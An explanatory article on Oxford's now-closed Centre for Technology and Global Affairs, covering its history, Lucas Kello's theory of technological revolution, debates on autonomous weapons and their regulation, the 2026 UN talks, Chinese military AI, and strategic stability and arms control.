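# The Oxford Centre for Technology and Global Affairs and its work on AI and international security

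## What the Centre was and how it worked

The Centre for Technology and Global Affairs was a research centre, now closed, in Oxford University's Department of Politics and International Relations. Its members studied how new technologies affect government, society and relations among states. Lucas Kello, a scholar of international relations, directed it, and the investor Artur Kluz provided the founding money.

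AI was one of six technologies on the Centre's agenda. Its fellows and guests wrote and spoke about weapons that choose their own targets, rivalry between the United States and China, the danger that new technology could turn a crisis into war, and the use of AI by governments and companies. These topics are part of AI governance in the broad sense, meaning the rules, institutions and practices that shape how people build and use AI. The similarly named Centre for the Governance of AI is a different organisation.

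### From a cyber programme to a closure notice

The Centre grew out of the Cyber Studies Programme, which the department set up in 2014. According to the University of Oxford's *The Cyber Studies Programme*, its researchers worked on cyber-attacks, online voting, and the privacy and security of digital identity systems, and Estonia was both a partner and a frequent subject. In Tallinn, they also gave Estonian students from non-technical fields three days of lectures and a simulated cyber crisis. This was the first in a series funded by the European Social Fund and the Estonian Government, according to Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations.

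When Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations announced the Centre, it said the Centre built on this programme and cited the hacking incidents of the 2016 US presidential election as part of the backdrop. It also called the Centre the first global research initiative on technology in a political science department at any major university. The claim is narrower than it sounds because it covers only political science departments, but it fits Kello's aim of getting political scientists to treat technology as a central part of their subject. The department's head, Louise Fawcett, introduced an essay by Kello on that theme in the department's magazine, *Inspires* (2018).

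Accounts of who thought of the Centre differ slightly. The Centre's *About us* credits Kluz with the "founding vision" and names him as founding donor and chairman of the advisory board. Mikolaj Firlej, a research affiliate who later took a doctorate in law at Oxford, says in *Policy* (2023) that the original idea was his. Both may be right, since the Centre needed both an idea and funding. In *Building Bridges between Technology and the Future of Global Affairs*, Kluz complained that too few public policies allowed new technologies to thrive, and hoped the Centre would propose rules that release their benefits while reducing their dangers. Kluz Ventures, which provided the core funding, invests in such technologies, so the donor's interest in the subject was commercial as well as philanthropic.

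The first seminar under the Centre's name was scheduled for 11 October 2017, with Jieun Baek as speaker, but the organisers cancelled it. Oxford Talks' *Dr Lucas Kello*, a dated list of the events Kello spoke at, hosted or organised, shows Baek speaking on 8 November about technology and regime survival in North Korea. A week later, Elsa Kania gave the first talk on AI, about competition between the United States and China. The last seminar listed for the Centre, on 15 January 2020, was also about AI. Neil Renic of the University of Hamburg spoke on when to regulate autonomous weapons. After that, Kello's talks are listed under other Oxford series.

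The publication archive stops three months later, on 18 April 2020, with an entry on a workshop about the space industry. Kello convened that workshop in June 2019 with sponsorship from the UK Space Agency, according to the University of Oxford's *Lucas Kello*. The Centre was visibly active for about two and a half years, from its first seminar to its last publication.

Its website now carries a one-sentence notice that the Centre is closed, above a description still written in the present tense. Neither the website, the department's pages nor the biographies of people who worked there give a date or reason for the closure. The Centre's recorded activity stops in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, but any link between the pandemic and the closure is a guess. Kello remained at Oxford, where he is now Professor of Technology and Geopolitics.

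### People, seminars and an archive

The six strands were cyber issues, AI, robotics, outer space, nuclear issues and blockchain, the shared digital ledger on which cryptocurrencies run. The department planned a research programme for each, but only the Cyber Studies Programme already existed. In *Bio*, Firlej (2023) also mentions supporting an AI research programme.

The Centre's members included faculty, senior visiting fellows, researchers and postgraduates, along with experts from other departments and universities. Many had their main post elsewhere. Max Smeets, who spoke on cyber weapons in March 2018, was a research associate of the Centre while also a fellow at Stanford University. An arrangement like this brings in a wide range of people cheaply. It also means that the Centre had no collective position on AI, and that a fellow's article is evidence only of that fellow's views.

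The Centre regularly held a lunchtime seminar, usually on a Wednesday at half past twelve, with a warm lunch beforehand. The guests came largely from outside the university: officials from the Cabinet Office and the Foreign Office, two former heads of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, journalists, security analysts at private firms, and Tantum Collins of the AI company DeepMind. This was deliberate, as the Centre's *Impact Mission* set one academic aim and two others, which were to influence policy and to build a network of companies and public bodies. Larger events served the same purpose. Titles in *All Pages*, an index of the Centre's website, include a workshop on the drone industry, another with the UK's Department for International Development, an executive course in cybersecurity and a partnership agreement with Smart Dubai.

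The Centre's publications archive listed both reports it had issued itself and work its members had published elsewhere, such as Kello's book with Yale University Press and articles on AI in weapons by Jai Galliott, one of its fellows. The archive is therefore a better guide to the members' interests than to the Centre's own output.

### How much of the work was about AI

The archive is still on the department's website and holds 48 entries. Six titles mention AI or autonomous weapons and fifteen contain the word "cyber". None mentions nuclear issues, although these were an official strand of the Centre's work.

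| Archive page | Dates of entries | Entries | Titles naming AI or autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 2019 to April 2020 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | August 2018 to March 2019 | 12 | 3 |
| 3 | December 2017 to August 2018 | 12 | 2 |
| 4 | January 2015 to November 2017 | 12 | 0 |

One in eight slightly understates the Centre's share, because the twelve oldest entries, on the last page of the department's *CTGA publication archive*, date from before its first seminar and really belong to the Cyber Studies Programme. Without them the share is one in six. The six titles all appeared within nine months, from 25 June 2018 (on the archive's third page) to 8 March 2019 (on its first), and the eleven later entries include no others. Four of the six concern military power or the contest between political systems, including a paper on the second page about autonomous weapons and the armed forces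 of South-East Asia. The other two share their titles with events the Centre held with a software company, r4 Technologies.

The seminars followed a similar pattern. Oxford Talks lists 31 talks under the Centre's name that are not marked as cancelled, and six of them have AI or autonomous weapons in the title. Both counts are rough, because the list of talks has gaps and titles don't always show the subject. One example is a 2018 paper on "automation, attention and engagement" in democracies. But no reasonable correction would change the conclusion that the Centre worked mainly on cyber issues, with a steady secondary interest in AI.

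The Centre's best-documented AI event was a workshop at Lady Margaret Hall, an Oxford college, on 16 March 2018. The Centre organised it with r4 and the data analytics company Palantir, and r4 and Kluz Ventures paid for it. The Centre's report, *Workshop on Applied Artificial Intelligence* (2018), has two halves that do not fit together well. The first promotes "organizational yield", a management discipline in which AI links a company's departments and recommends actions to its executives. Most of this material came from r4, whose regional manager had given a seminar on the same idea five weeks earlier. It reads like a sales presentation and is poor evidence for anything except what r4 was selling.

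The half on ethics is more useful. Participants wanted a person to review any algorithmic decision that might harm someone's rights, with checks that the reviewer does not simply approve the machine's output. They thought designers should collect as little personal information as the task allows, and that people affected by a significant decision should be able to get an explanation they can understand. They also treated bias as a problem of whole data systems, because one dataset often derives from others that earlier algorithms have altered.

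The report is inconsistent on codes of conduct. Its opening recommendations call an ethical code for companies "essential", but its conclusion says that producing a workable code that is not out of date on publication "may ultimately be a Sisyphean ordeal", and that organisations should develop better frameworks for discussion instead. Perhaps the participants disagreed and the drafters kept both views. A reader in government would have been unsure which to act on, though the closing proposal, to classify AI applications by their value and risk, was concrete enough. A follow-up with r4 on strategies for adopting AI took place in May 2019.

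Rules for companies came up again when Roberto Viola, the European Commission's director general for digital policy, spoke on 29 January 2019. According to the Centre's *Roberto Viola Discusses the European Approach to AI and Ethics* (2019), Viola presented the "human-centric" ethics guidelines that the Commission was due to publish that April, which had drawn more than 500 comments. The write-up ends with questions, including how binding the guidelines would be and how the Commission would deal with AI developed outside Europe, but records no answers.

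On 1 November 2019, Hubert Etienne, a philosopher at Facebook AI Research and a research associate of the Centre, criticised the Moral Machine, an online experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that asks people whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot spare everyone. According to the summary in the Centre's *Hubert Etienne Reviews Ethical Questions Relating to Autonomous Vehicles*, he argued that the experimenters had left serious philosophical dilemmas unaddressed, that it is morally risky to spread such cars while those dilemmas remain open, and that flawed methods of computing a social choice from people's answers endanger democracy more widely.

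### Kello's three orders of revolution

These events did not rest on a shared theory. The closest thing the Centre had to one was *The Virtual Weapon and International Order*, a book by its director, Kello, published in 2017 as the Centre was starting up. In it, Kello proposed a scale of three orders for judging whether a new technology is revolutionary for world politics, with the third order being the mildest. *Today's Revolution* (Eichensehr, 2018), a review by a legal scholar, defines the three orders.

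In a third-order revolution, or "systemic disruption", the actors and their aims stay the same. States still want to survive and keep their dealings stable, but the technology upsets the calculations they use to do so. In Kello's cyber example, nobody can be sure how a cyber weapon will behave once released, victims struggle to establish who attacked them, and attack is easier than defence. A government that finds hostile code in its power grid may therefore misjudge who put it there or why, and feel that it must act immediately, so two rational states can end up in a conflict that neither intended.

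In a second-order revolution, or "systemic revision", a state or group of states rejects the common purposes of the international order and the accepted limits on war, and technology helps it act on that rejection. North Korea's cyber operations are the book's main case. The problem comes from a state's aims, so better information about who did what would not solve it. Kello did not limit the category to malign actors, and his examples outside the cyber field are the Soviet Union's pursuit of world revolution and the project of European union.

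The deepest change is a first-order revolution, or "systems change", which concerns "not the balance of power but the balance of players". Actors other than states, such as activist hackers and technology firms, gain enough influence to change the makeup of the international system. Kello called the result a sovereignty gap, in which private groups threaten national security, private firms provide some of that security, and private culprits can intervene in disputes between governments and make them worse. In this account, states keep their primacy but lose some of their control.

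Kello held that cyberspace works at all three levels at once, in different degrees. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, questioned how large those degrees are in *An Uneasy Unpeace*, a Wall Street Journal review of January 2018. He accused Kello's book of confusing the possible with the actual, since hackers had done few of the many things they could do, such as shutting down the whole US electrical grid or disabling nuclear submarines. He particularly disliked the book's claim that putting cyber on a level with nuclear weapons "inflates the relative significance of the atom bomb". He proposed North Korea as a test, arguing that American cyber forces had surely been ordered to do their utmost against its nuclear programme, yet the pace of its successful tests had increased over the previous year.

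The Centre restated Kello's side in *Lucas Kello's Book "The Virtual Weapon" Reviewed in The Wall Street Journal*. It argued that cyberspace is the more transformative technology because it has changed political and social life as well as military affairs, and because computer systems are so complex and change so fast. This does not fully answer Allison, who was asking how dangerous cyber weapons are and what they have achieved. Kello was measuring how much of life the technology touches, and a technology can affect all of life yet decide few conflicts. On the evidence of 2018, Allison had the stronger argument about danger. That does not undermine the three orders, which classify kinds of change regardless of how much of each has happened.

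Kello built the scale for cyberspace, and the book's case studies are all cyber operations: the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, the hacking of Sony Pictures and the interference in the 2016 election. Eichensehr suggested that the scale could also be used for later technologies. Major Ryan Ratcliffe applied it to AI in the Marine Corps Gazette (2023). He thought it futile to make specific predictions about AI, so he listed observable signs for each order instead, which answers Allison's complaint about "coulds". A state handing a private company some of the powers of government would point to systems change. Sales of Chinese and Russian surveillance technology, followed by a turn towards authoritarian rule in the buying countries, would point to systemic revision. A strong state trying out autonomous weapons in a minor war would be one sign of systemic disruption.

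## Autonomous weapons: what they should do and when to regulate them

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. Most public argument is about whether states should ban these weapons. Jai Galliott, one of the Centre's visiting fellows, thought this argument distracted people from a simpler use of AI, building weapons that will not hit a hospital. *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (Galliott and Scholz, 2018) calls this proposal "minimally-just autonomy", or MinAI.

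The Centre's summary of Galliott's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* leaves out his co-author, Jason Scholz. Both men worked closely with the Australian military. Galliott, a former naval officer, led a research group at the Australian Defence Force Academy, and Scholz was chief scientist of a company that develops autonomous systems for the Department of Defence.

### How minimally-just autonomy works

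People choose the target through the normal military process and load its details into the weapon, which never picks a target of its own. As the weapon approaches, its AI searches the target area for a short list of protected things: symbols such as the Red Cross, signals of surrender, and sites such as hospitals, schools and places of worship, whose locations the designers can store in advance. If it finds one that the planners did not expect, it overrides the order and switches to a failsafe, such as aborting the strike. It also keeps a log for later review. If it finds nothing, the strike goes ahead.

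Galliott and Scholz contrasted this with "maximally-just" autonomy, or MaxAI, in which a machine judges everything that is ethically permissible. Their example was the "ethical governor", a prototype by Ronald Arkin that checks each lethal action a robot proposes against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Such a machine has to judge whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain (proportionality), while MinAI only has to recognise a few things that are always off limits.

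They granted that MaxAI had one advantage, since it could carry out a morally required attack even if the engineers had not foreseen the need for it. But they thought that more complex moral reasoning gives a machine more chances to make fatal errors of its own. They therefore concluded that there is a duty to build MinAI and that building MaxAI is optional at best.

Some of their supporting evidence is out of date. They doubted that advanced AI would arrive soon or fit in a cheap, disposable weapon, and AI has since advanced much further than they allowed for. But the case for MinAI doesn't depend on those doubts, because better AI also improves detectors.

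Invented figures can illustrate what the proposal would and would not achieve. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 planned strikes would hit protected sites by mistake, and that a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly halts 2% of the other 980.

| Invented example | Would hit a protected site | Lawful target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon halts the strike | 19 | about 20 | about 39 |
| Strike goes ahead | 1 | about 960 | about 961 |

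The detector prevents 19 of the 20 mistakes but also halts about 20 lawful strikes. About half of its halts are therefore false alarms, which many commanders might accept. But if only two strikes in 1,000 were mistaken, the same detector would stop about two and still halt about 20 lawful ones, or ten false alarms for every correct halt. Some of those lawful strikes would have protected soldiers or civilians under attack, so false alarms can also lead to deaths. Galliott and Scholz did not estimate this harm or how often mistaken strikes happen, and a commander would need both figures to decide whether to leave the detector on.

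If the detector misses a protected site, however, the people there are no worse off than they would have been with an ordinary weapon. This is the best point in the proposal's favour, and it holds unless planners grow careless because they trust the detector. Galliott and Scholz raised a similar worry about more ambitious systems, whose operators might lose the habit of moral judgement. With the figures above, planners would have to make 20 times as many mistakes (400 in 1,000 strikes) before the weapons hit as many protected sites as before. If the detector caught only half of the protected sites, twice as many mistakes would be enough.

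### Errors, false symbols and the question of acceptance

Real detection rates would depend heavily on what the weapon has to detect. A red cross painted on a roof is designed to be seen, but surrender is harder to recognize because a white cloth may be a signal or laundry. Galliott and Scholz accepted that some items on their list are harder than others and expected the technology to improve.

In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2024) argued that following the laws of war is much harder for a machine than it looks, because the rules differ in kind, their terms vary in meaning, and applying them takes reasoning about the whole situation. MinAI avoids much of this difficulty by replacing rules with a list of things to look for. But the list would soon grow, because some of the things it would need to include, such as passenger trains, carry no protective symbol. One of the incidents Galliott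 and Scholz wanted to prevent was a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge just as a passenger train arrived.

Critics also doubt that autonomous weapons can reliably recognise people who are out of the fight. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* replies that this objection wrongly treats reliability as a simple measure. The same argument also weakens optimistic claims about reliability, because a detector that scores 95% in clear weather may do much worse in smoke.

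An enemy could also try to fool the detector. Researchers had altered stop signs with marks that looked like ordinary wear, and an image classifier labelled every one as a 45-mph speed sign. Similar marks might stop a weapon from detecting a red cross, or make it detect one where people see none. Galliott and Scholz answered with a second experiment, in which a system that first located the sign in the scene and then classified it made no errors. The stop-sign researchers had skipped the locating step by cropping their pictures by hand. This is a fair criticism of their result, but the second experiment shows only that one attack failed against one kind of system. Galliott and Scholz called for more research and proposed giving everyone access to the code and training images, so that others could find weaknesses and engineers could fix them. Armed forces might well refuse, since open code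 also helps attackers.

An easier trick is to paint a real red cross on an ammunition store. This is perfidy, a violation of the laws of war. Galliott and Scholz replied that planners could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross and use surveillance to watch for further misuse, since the symbol is so distinctive. Their main reply was that the weapon reacts only to protected things that planners did not expect. Once planners know the symbol is being misused, they can mark it as expected and the strike goes ahead.

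That last reply solves the problem but weakens the safeguard. If planners can tell the weapon to expect a red cross, a commander who is mistaken about the site or doesn't care can do the same. MinAI therefore protects people much better from ignorance and accident than from deliberate crime.

Campaigners could also object that a weapon with a humanitarian safety device makes autonomous weapons in general easier to accept. Galliott and Scholz did not answer this directly, but they said that normal targeting procedures would keep the risks under control and that a ban on AI in weapons might block devices that save lives. They also noted that the United States stayed out of the Ottawa treaty banning landmines and turned instead to mines that destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time.

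The point about targeting procedures is sound for the weapon they described. A guided bomb with a red-cross detector does not select its own targets, so a treaty on autonomous weapons need not affect it. But this weakens their complaint about a ban. They took the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to want all AI out of weapons, and a 2017 letter to Australia's prime minister did oppose "weaponizing AI". But its signatories feared machines deciding "who lives and dies", and a MinAI bomb can only call off an attack that people have ordered. Someone could consistently support such bombs and a ban on weapons that choose their own targets.

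The objection is stronger if an army fits the detector to a weapon that chooses its own targets, a use Galliott and Scholz also had in mind. Officials might then treat a certified detector as proof that the whole weapon is lawful, even if the weapon can't tell a soldier from a farmer.

To put the idea into practice, they relied on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. A modified weapon needs a new review, so adding MinAI would trigger one. They wanted reviewers to examine both the hardware and the decisions built into the software, and suggested that the ability to recognise protected objects might become a recommended standard.

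Such reviews have since come up in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected to draft wording that presented measures to prevent harm as additional to states' legal obligations, because many states are already obliged to conduct Article 36 reviews. Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt later proposed a longer list of 11 ethical principles for the design of military AI in *Taming the Killer Robot*.

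### A regional framework for South-East Asia

A detector can make a single strike safer, but it does not stop neighbouring states from alarming one another with new drones. Galliott examined this problem in South-East Asia in *Closing the Capability Gap*, an article in the journal Asian Security. He traced the spread of drones through the region and found that governments were buying uncrewed systems faster than divided international talks could produce rules. He called this an inflection point, at which ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, could still influence how the technology spread.

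He proposed an ASEAN-led framework, suited to the region, for developing these systems. He argued that, with rules to reduce tension and accidents, uncrewed aircraft and vessels would help ASEAN respond to military and non-military threats and so make the region safer. Without such rules, buying the same systems could add to the tension.

The purchases have gone ahead. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *ASEAN Bulletin Issue 5* reports significant interest in autonomous weapons and in AI that supports military decisions, despite modest defence budgets. In a December 2025 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Mei Ching Liu noted that Indonesia and Malaysia were interested in loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving onto a target. Vietnamese frigates carry close-range defensive guns that might already count as autonomous weapons. Armed drones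 did real damage in the border conflict between Thailand and Cambodia.

Regulation has lagged behind, and ASEAN's statements express shared concern without providing a framework. Its defence ministers issued a statement on AI in February 2025. Later that year, its foreign ministers expressed concern about the effect of autonomous weapons on regional and international stability, according to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The commentary urged ASEAN to build on this work and shape the region's norms before others did, which is close to what Galliott had called for years earlier. In October 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published a briefing on ASEAN and the governance of these weapons.

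ASEAN's members also disagree about global rules. When Liu wrote, only Cambodia, Laos, the Philippines and Singapore were full parties to the convention under which the UN talks take place. The Philippines favoured a binding treaty but did not join a statement, delivered by Brazil in September 2025, that called for negotiations. Thailand, only an observer, did join it. Singapore backed a more cautious statement with Australia, Britain and Canada. An ASEAN framework could start with something narrower than a treaty, such as agreed procedures for drones near borders and in crowded sea lanes, but even that would require more agreement than members have reached so far.

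### Renic on the right moment

Galliott wanted ASEAN to act while the technology was still spreading. Neil Renic, a guest speaker at the Centre, asked whether timing makes a difference to weapons law in general. The abstract in the University of Oxford's *Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2020) divides regulation into three types by timing: *ex ante*, before anyone has used the weapon in battle; *in media res*, while it is new and not yet widely used; and *post facto*, after long and wide use. Renic drew on six historical cases, which the abstract does not name, and then turned to autonomous weapons.

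He had published his view of autonomous weapons a few months earlier in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a post on a blog run by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The blog does not speak for the ICRC. *Autonomous Weapons Systems* begins with a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive.

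Renic argued that the best chance to regulate a weapon comes early, in a "viability window" when people expect a battle-ready version soon but no army has used it. Before then, governments can dismiss the danger as fantasy. Once the weapon is close to ready, the prospect of many states rushing to buy it gives campaigners the urgency they need.

His main evidence was the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers. For almost a decade, states had rejected proposed bans because they thought such weapons were science fiction. In the early to mid-1990s, the lasers became advanced enough to sell, many governments stopped being indifferent, and the ban followed.

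Renic saw that the comparison had limits. Permanent blindness is an unusually horrifying injury, so campaigners could invoke the rule against unnecessary suffering. But a person killed by an autonomous weapon suffers much the same harm as one killed by a weapon under human control. The stronger objection to autonomous weapons is that they may attack the wrong people, which is harder to show in advance.

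The approach of a usable weapon can also make a ban harder to get, as it did with aerial bombing. In 1899 states agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. By 1907 military aviation looked far more promising, and France, Germany and Italy, which had all made progress in it, opposed a renewal. Italy dropped bombs from an aircraft four years later. Armed forces wanted the weapon more as it became more feared. Blinding lasers had little military value, so fear of them met less resistance. Renic allowed that some states might oppose regulation however urgent it became, but the 1907 case suggests a stronger qualification, that the window helps mainly when armed forces do not much want the weapon.

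In *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil argues instead that limits agreed in advance appeal only to unusually far-sighted states that expect to lose their early lead soon. He draws on data about such agreements since 1850 and on case studies of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems. On his view, campaigners should worry less about whether a weapon is imminent and more about whether its leading developers expect rivals to catch up.

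### The UN talks in late 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2013, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which they also used to ban blinding lasers. An expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 after three years of work, according to a United Nations transcript. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed opening negotiations on rules to limit killing by machines without human control.

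The convention's review conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026. The convention has 128 member countries and decides by consensus, so any member can stop an agreement. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States.

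Whether Renic's window is still open depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. As of May 2025, the expert group's working definition covered any weapon system that can select and engage a target without a human user intervening in those tasks. Liu pointed out that Israel's Iron Dome missile defence might already meet that definition. Iron Dome was in service long before Renic described the window, so it had already closed for weapons of that kind.

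Most campaigners worry more about drones that find and attack targets by themselves than about machines that shoot down rockets. For these drones, the evidence suggests that the world has just passed from Renic's *ex ante* stage to *in media res*. Activists told the Associated Press that such drones had struck in a few conflict zones but were not yet in widespread use. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* goes further, describing the weapons as already here and spreading fast. On either account, the time Renic thought best for a ban has probably passed.

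His argument is still useful because he thought a ban would go a long way towards stigmatising these weapons even without the United States and Russia. Campaigners at the November conference said that most countries supported work towards a treaty, so the obstacle was the consensus rule more than indifference. A willing majority could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s. *Next Steps towards Regulating Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), by the campaign group Article 36, argued that talks had advanced far enough for negotiations to start, and that rules would protect civilians even if some states stayed out. Such a treaty would not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons, at least at first, but it would have more effect than another two years of discussion that Russia can end by objecting.

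Canfil's theory gives some reason to think that the great powers could change their minds. Drones are cheap and spread quickly, so a state that leads today has reason to expect others to copy it. Neither Russia nor the United States seemed influenced by that prospect in November.

A disaster might push governments to regulate. In a later post for the same blog, Renic wrote that regulating a new weapon sometimes takes "shock", a practical demonstration of harm, though he warned that campaigners who use it carelessly can damage their own cause. Trabucco, a scholar of military law at the University of Copenhagen, lists waiting for a first catastrophe as one of governments' options, alongside adapting the law in advance and finding a middle way through policy. By 2028, when the current talks are due to finish, armies may be using these drones widely. Any rules would then come after the fact,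 when Collingridge expected control to be slowest and most expensive.

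## Great-power rivalry, strategic stability and AI in government

### Why the Chinese military expected AI to change war

Elsa Kania was more concerned with what happens when two rival armies rely on AI for planning, intelligence and command, as well as in weapons, than with the particular machines a treaty on autonomous weapons would limit. Kania, then an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, spoke at the Centre on 15 November 2017 and published a long report 13 days later. The abstract of her talk, in the Centre's *Singularity on the Battlefield*, repeats whole sentences from the report's summary, so the report is a good guide to her talk.

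In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) used Chinese-language articles, official plans and patents to work out what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expected from AI. PLA writers called present-day warfare "informatized", meaning dependent on sensors, networks and digital communications. They expected "intelligentized" warfare to come next, with AI as central to it as information technology was to informatized warfare. Major General Wang Kebin described three steps: digitise the equipment, connect it, then make it intelligent. The first two steps had left the PLA struggling to process all the data it collected, and the third would help with this.

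The PLA had been slow to adopt information technology and feared falling a generation behind the United States again. It studied American projects closely, including Deep Green, a Pentagon programme designed to generate options for commanders and predict the results. But the deepest impression came from the 2016 match in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go. PLA strategists held high-level seminars on the match and took it as proof that a machine could handle the kind of planning that war requires. The comparison is weak, because Go players can see the whole board and the rules never change. But the strategists' view of the match helps explain why the PLA wanted AI to advise its commanders as well as to fly its drones.

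Some Chinese writers predicted a battlefield "singularity", when combat moves too fast for the human mind. Commanders would then supervise the machines ("on the loop") instead of taking part in each decision ("in the loop"). Kania thought the PLA might accept this more readily than the US military would, but she saw reasons for doubt. Senior Chinese officers distrusted their subordinates and liked to control units directly. They might see AI as more reliable than a junior officer, or worry that it was one more thing outside their control. The Communist Party might also reject systems that seemed to threaten its authority. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, had recently shut down two chatbots that criticised the Party.

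An arms race in such systems could make a crisis harder to manage because each side would fear deciding second. If one army automates its decisions to act sooner, its rival must do the same or act later, and fighting could then escalate before either government has chosen to escalate. Kania also expected surprises when American and Chinese systems interacted. The systems would have been trained on different data, and AI makes mistakes that no person would make, so one side could mistake the other's malfunction for a deliberate attack. Keeping a person in the loop only partly solves this, because if software has already sorted the intelligence, the officer who approves a strike may be approving the software's error. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, competition could also lead both countries to compromise on safety.

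Kania doubted that great powers would give up weapons they considered vital, so she did not expect a ban to work. She recommended thorough testing, fail-safes, and unofficial or semi-official talks between Americans and Chinese about dangers both countries want to avoid.

### How the forecast has held up

Kania was right about China's priorities. Xi Jinping has told the PLA to speed up intelligentization, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Progress has been slower than the slogans suggest. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from NBR, an American institute that studies Asia, describes AI-enabled command as the PLA's next goal after uncrewed systems, but a distant one. Kania had anticipated most of the obstacles, which include political risk, bias, unreliable systems and a shortage of talent and trustworthy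 data.

PLA researchers hope that better simulations will help by training troops who have never fought and by producing data for a future "command brain". The benefit is limited because a system that learns from simulated wars also learns the assumptions built into them, and better algorithms will not fix this. NBR also suggests that continuing corruption among senior officers could make China's leaders keener on AI-enabled command. If so, the PLA might adopt such systems because its leaders distrust their officers, before the systems are more reliable than those officers.

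In 2026, Patrick Cronin and Pinshan Lai of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, offered a milder account of China's motives than the usual one. According to Hvylya's *Beijing's Real Theory of Victory Does Not Require Firing a Shot*, they think China's main aim is to avoid fighting the United States at all. In their view, AI makes China more resilient and makes adversaries believe that resisting is not worth the losses. But they also think that intelligentized warfare "compresses escalation timelines". This supports Kania's worry about crises, because a deterrent that leaves less time to think can fail by accident, even if its owner never wanted a war.

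Kania's focus on the United States and China now looks too narrow. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...*, a Chatham House paper, Bego (2026) identifies trends that could make the race more multipolar, including a boom in defence technology, the pursuit of national control over AI, and the blurring of the line between civil and military technology, which Kania had treated mainly as a Chinese advantage. Talks between Washington and Beijing would still be useful, but they would cover less of the problem than in 2017.

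### Two ideas of strategic stability

Such talks are harder if the two sides disagree about what they are trying to keep stable. Heather Williams, then a lecturer at King's College London, spoke about this disagreement at the Centre on 28 February 2018. Her subject was emerging technology in general, and neither the Centre's notice for the seminar, *From ICBMs to Instagram*, nor its write-up mentions AI.

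Strategic stability is a condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first or engage in an arms race. In the Centre's write-up *Heather Williams discusses the impact of emerging technologies on nuclear escalation and arms control*, Williams says Western countries have usually applied the idea to nuclear forces alone, while Russia and China also include conventional forces. The seminar notice adds missile defences and information operations to the Russian and Chinese list.

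The US Senate took the narrow view when it approved New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. It found that long-range conventional weapons do not affect strategic stability between the two countries, as long as they are kept separate from nuclear ones. Wilkening (2020) quoted this finding in a list of possible responses to hypersonic weapons, under the option "Declare the problem does not exist".

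Some invented figures show why the difference obstructs arms control. Suppose that Russia has 1,000 nuclear warheads, that American conventional missiles could destroy 60% of them in a surprise attack, and that American defences could stop 100 of the rest. Russia could still hit back with 300. Now suppose both countries cut their arsenals to 500. After the same attack, Russia would have 200 warheads left, and only 100 would get through. The treaty would halve both arsenals but cut Russia's ability to retaliate by two-thirds. Russia would therefore have good reason to refuse a treaty that looks equal to an American negotiator who counts only warheads.

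Williams also asked how cyber weapons and social media might affect crisis stability, the part of strategic stability concerned with whether a crisis pushes either side to escalate. According to *Speeding Toward Instability*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, the United States has long tried to limit its adversaries' incentives to use nuclear weapons when tensions are high and signals are unclear. Cyber weapons and social media can both make signals less clear.

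Williams (2024), in *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*, cited James Acton's work on "entanglement", where the same space-based systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. During a conventional war, one side might hack such a system to blind the other's conventional forces. The victim could conclude that the attacker was preparing a nuclear strike and feel pressure to use its own nuclear weapons while it still could. It might also not know who the attacker was, an uncertainty Kello placed in his third order of revolution.

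The seminar notice included the question "Can a tweet start a war?" A leader's post might be a real threat, a boast to supporters or an impulse. A foreign government has to guess which, while its own citizens read the same words and demand a response. This could plausibly make a crisis worse, although a government that wants to avoid war can still telephone to ask what the post meant. New technology can also help. Williams and Jessica Cox have suggested that AI could help leaders understand events better during a crisis, and better satellites make it easier to check whether states are keeping their promises.

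### Trading unlike weapons

Williams proposed asymmetric arms control, in which the parties limit different kinds of weapons or behaviour instead of making matching cuts in the same kind. She later applied the idea to hypersonic glide vehicles in *Asymmetric arms control and strategic stability* (2019). A rocket launches the vehicle, which then glides towards its target at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, considers these vehicles well suited to defeating missile defences.

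This creates room for a trade in which each side limits something the other fears. Russia could limit its glide vehicles, for example, if the United States limited the defences the vehicles are meant to get past. The two sides would not need equal numbers of anything, or even a shared definition of stability.

*Technology Acquisition and Arms Control* (2022) argues that supporters of controls on hypersonic weapons have not determined exactly what problems the weapons pose. Some assume that the weapons' spread is dangerous, and others assume that any agreement will help. If glide vehicles add little to the threat from existing missiles, then in such a deal the United States would give up defences for very little in return.

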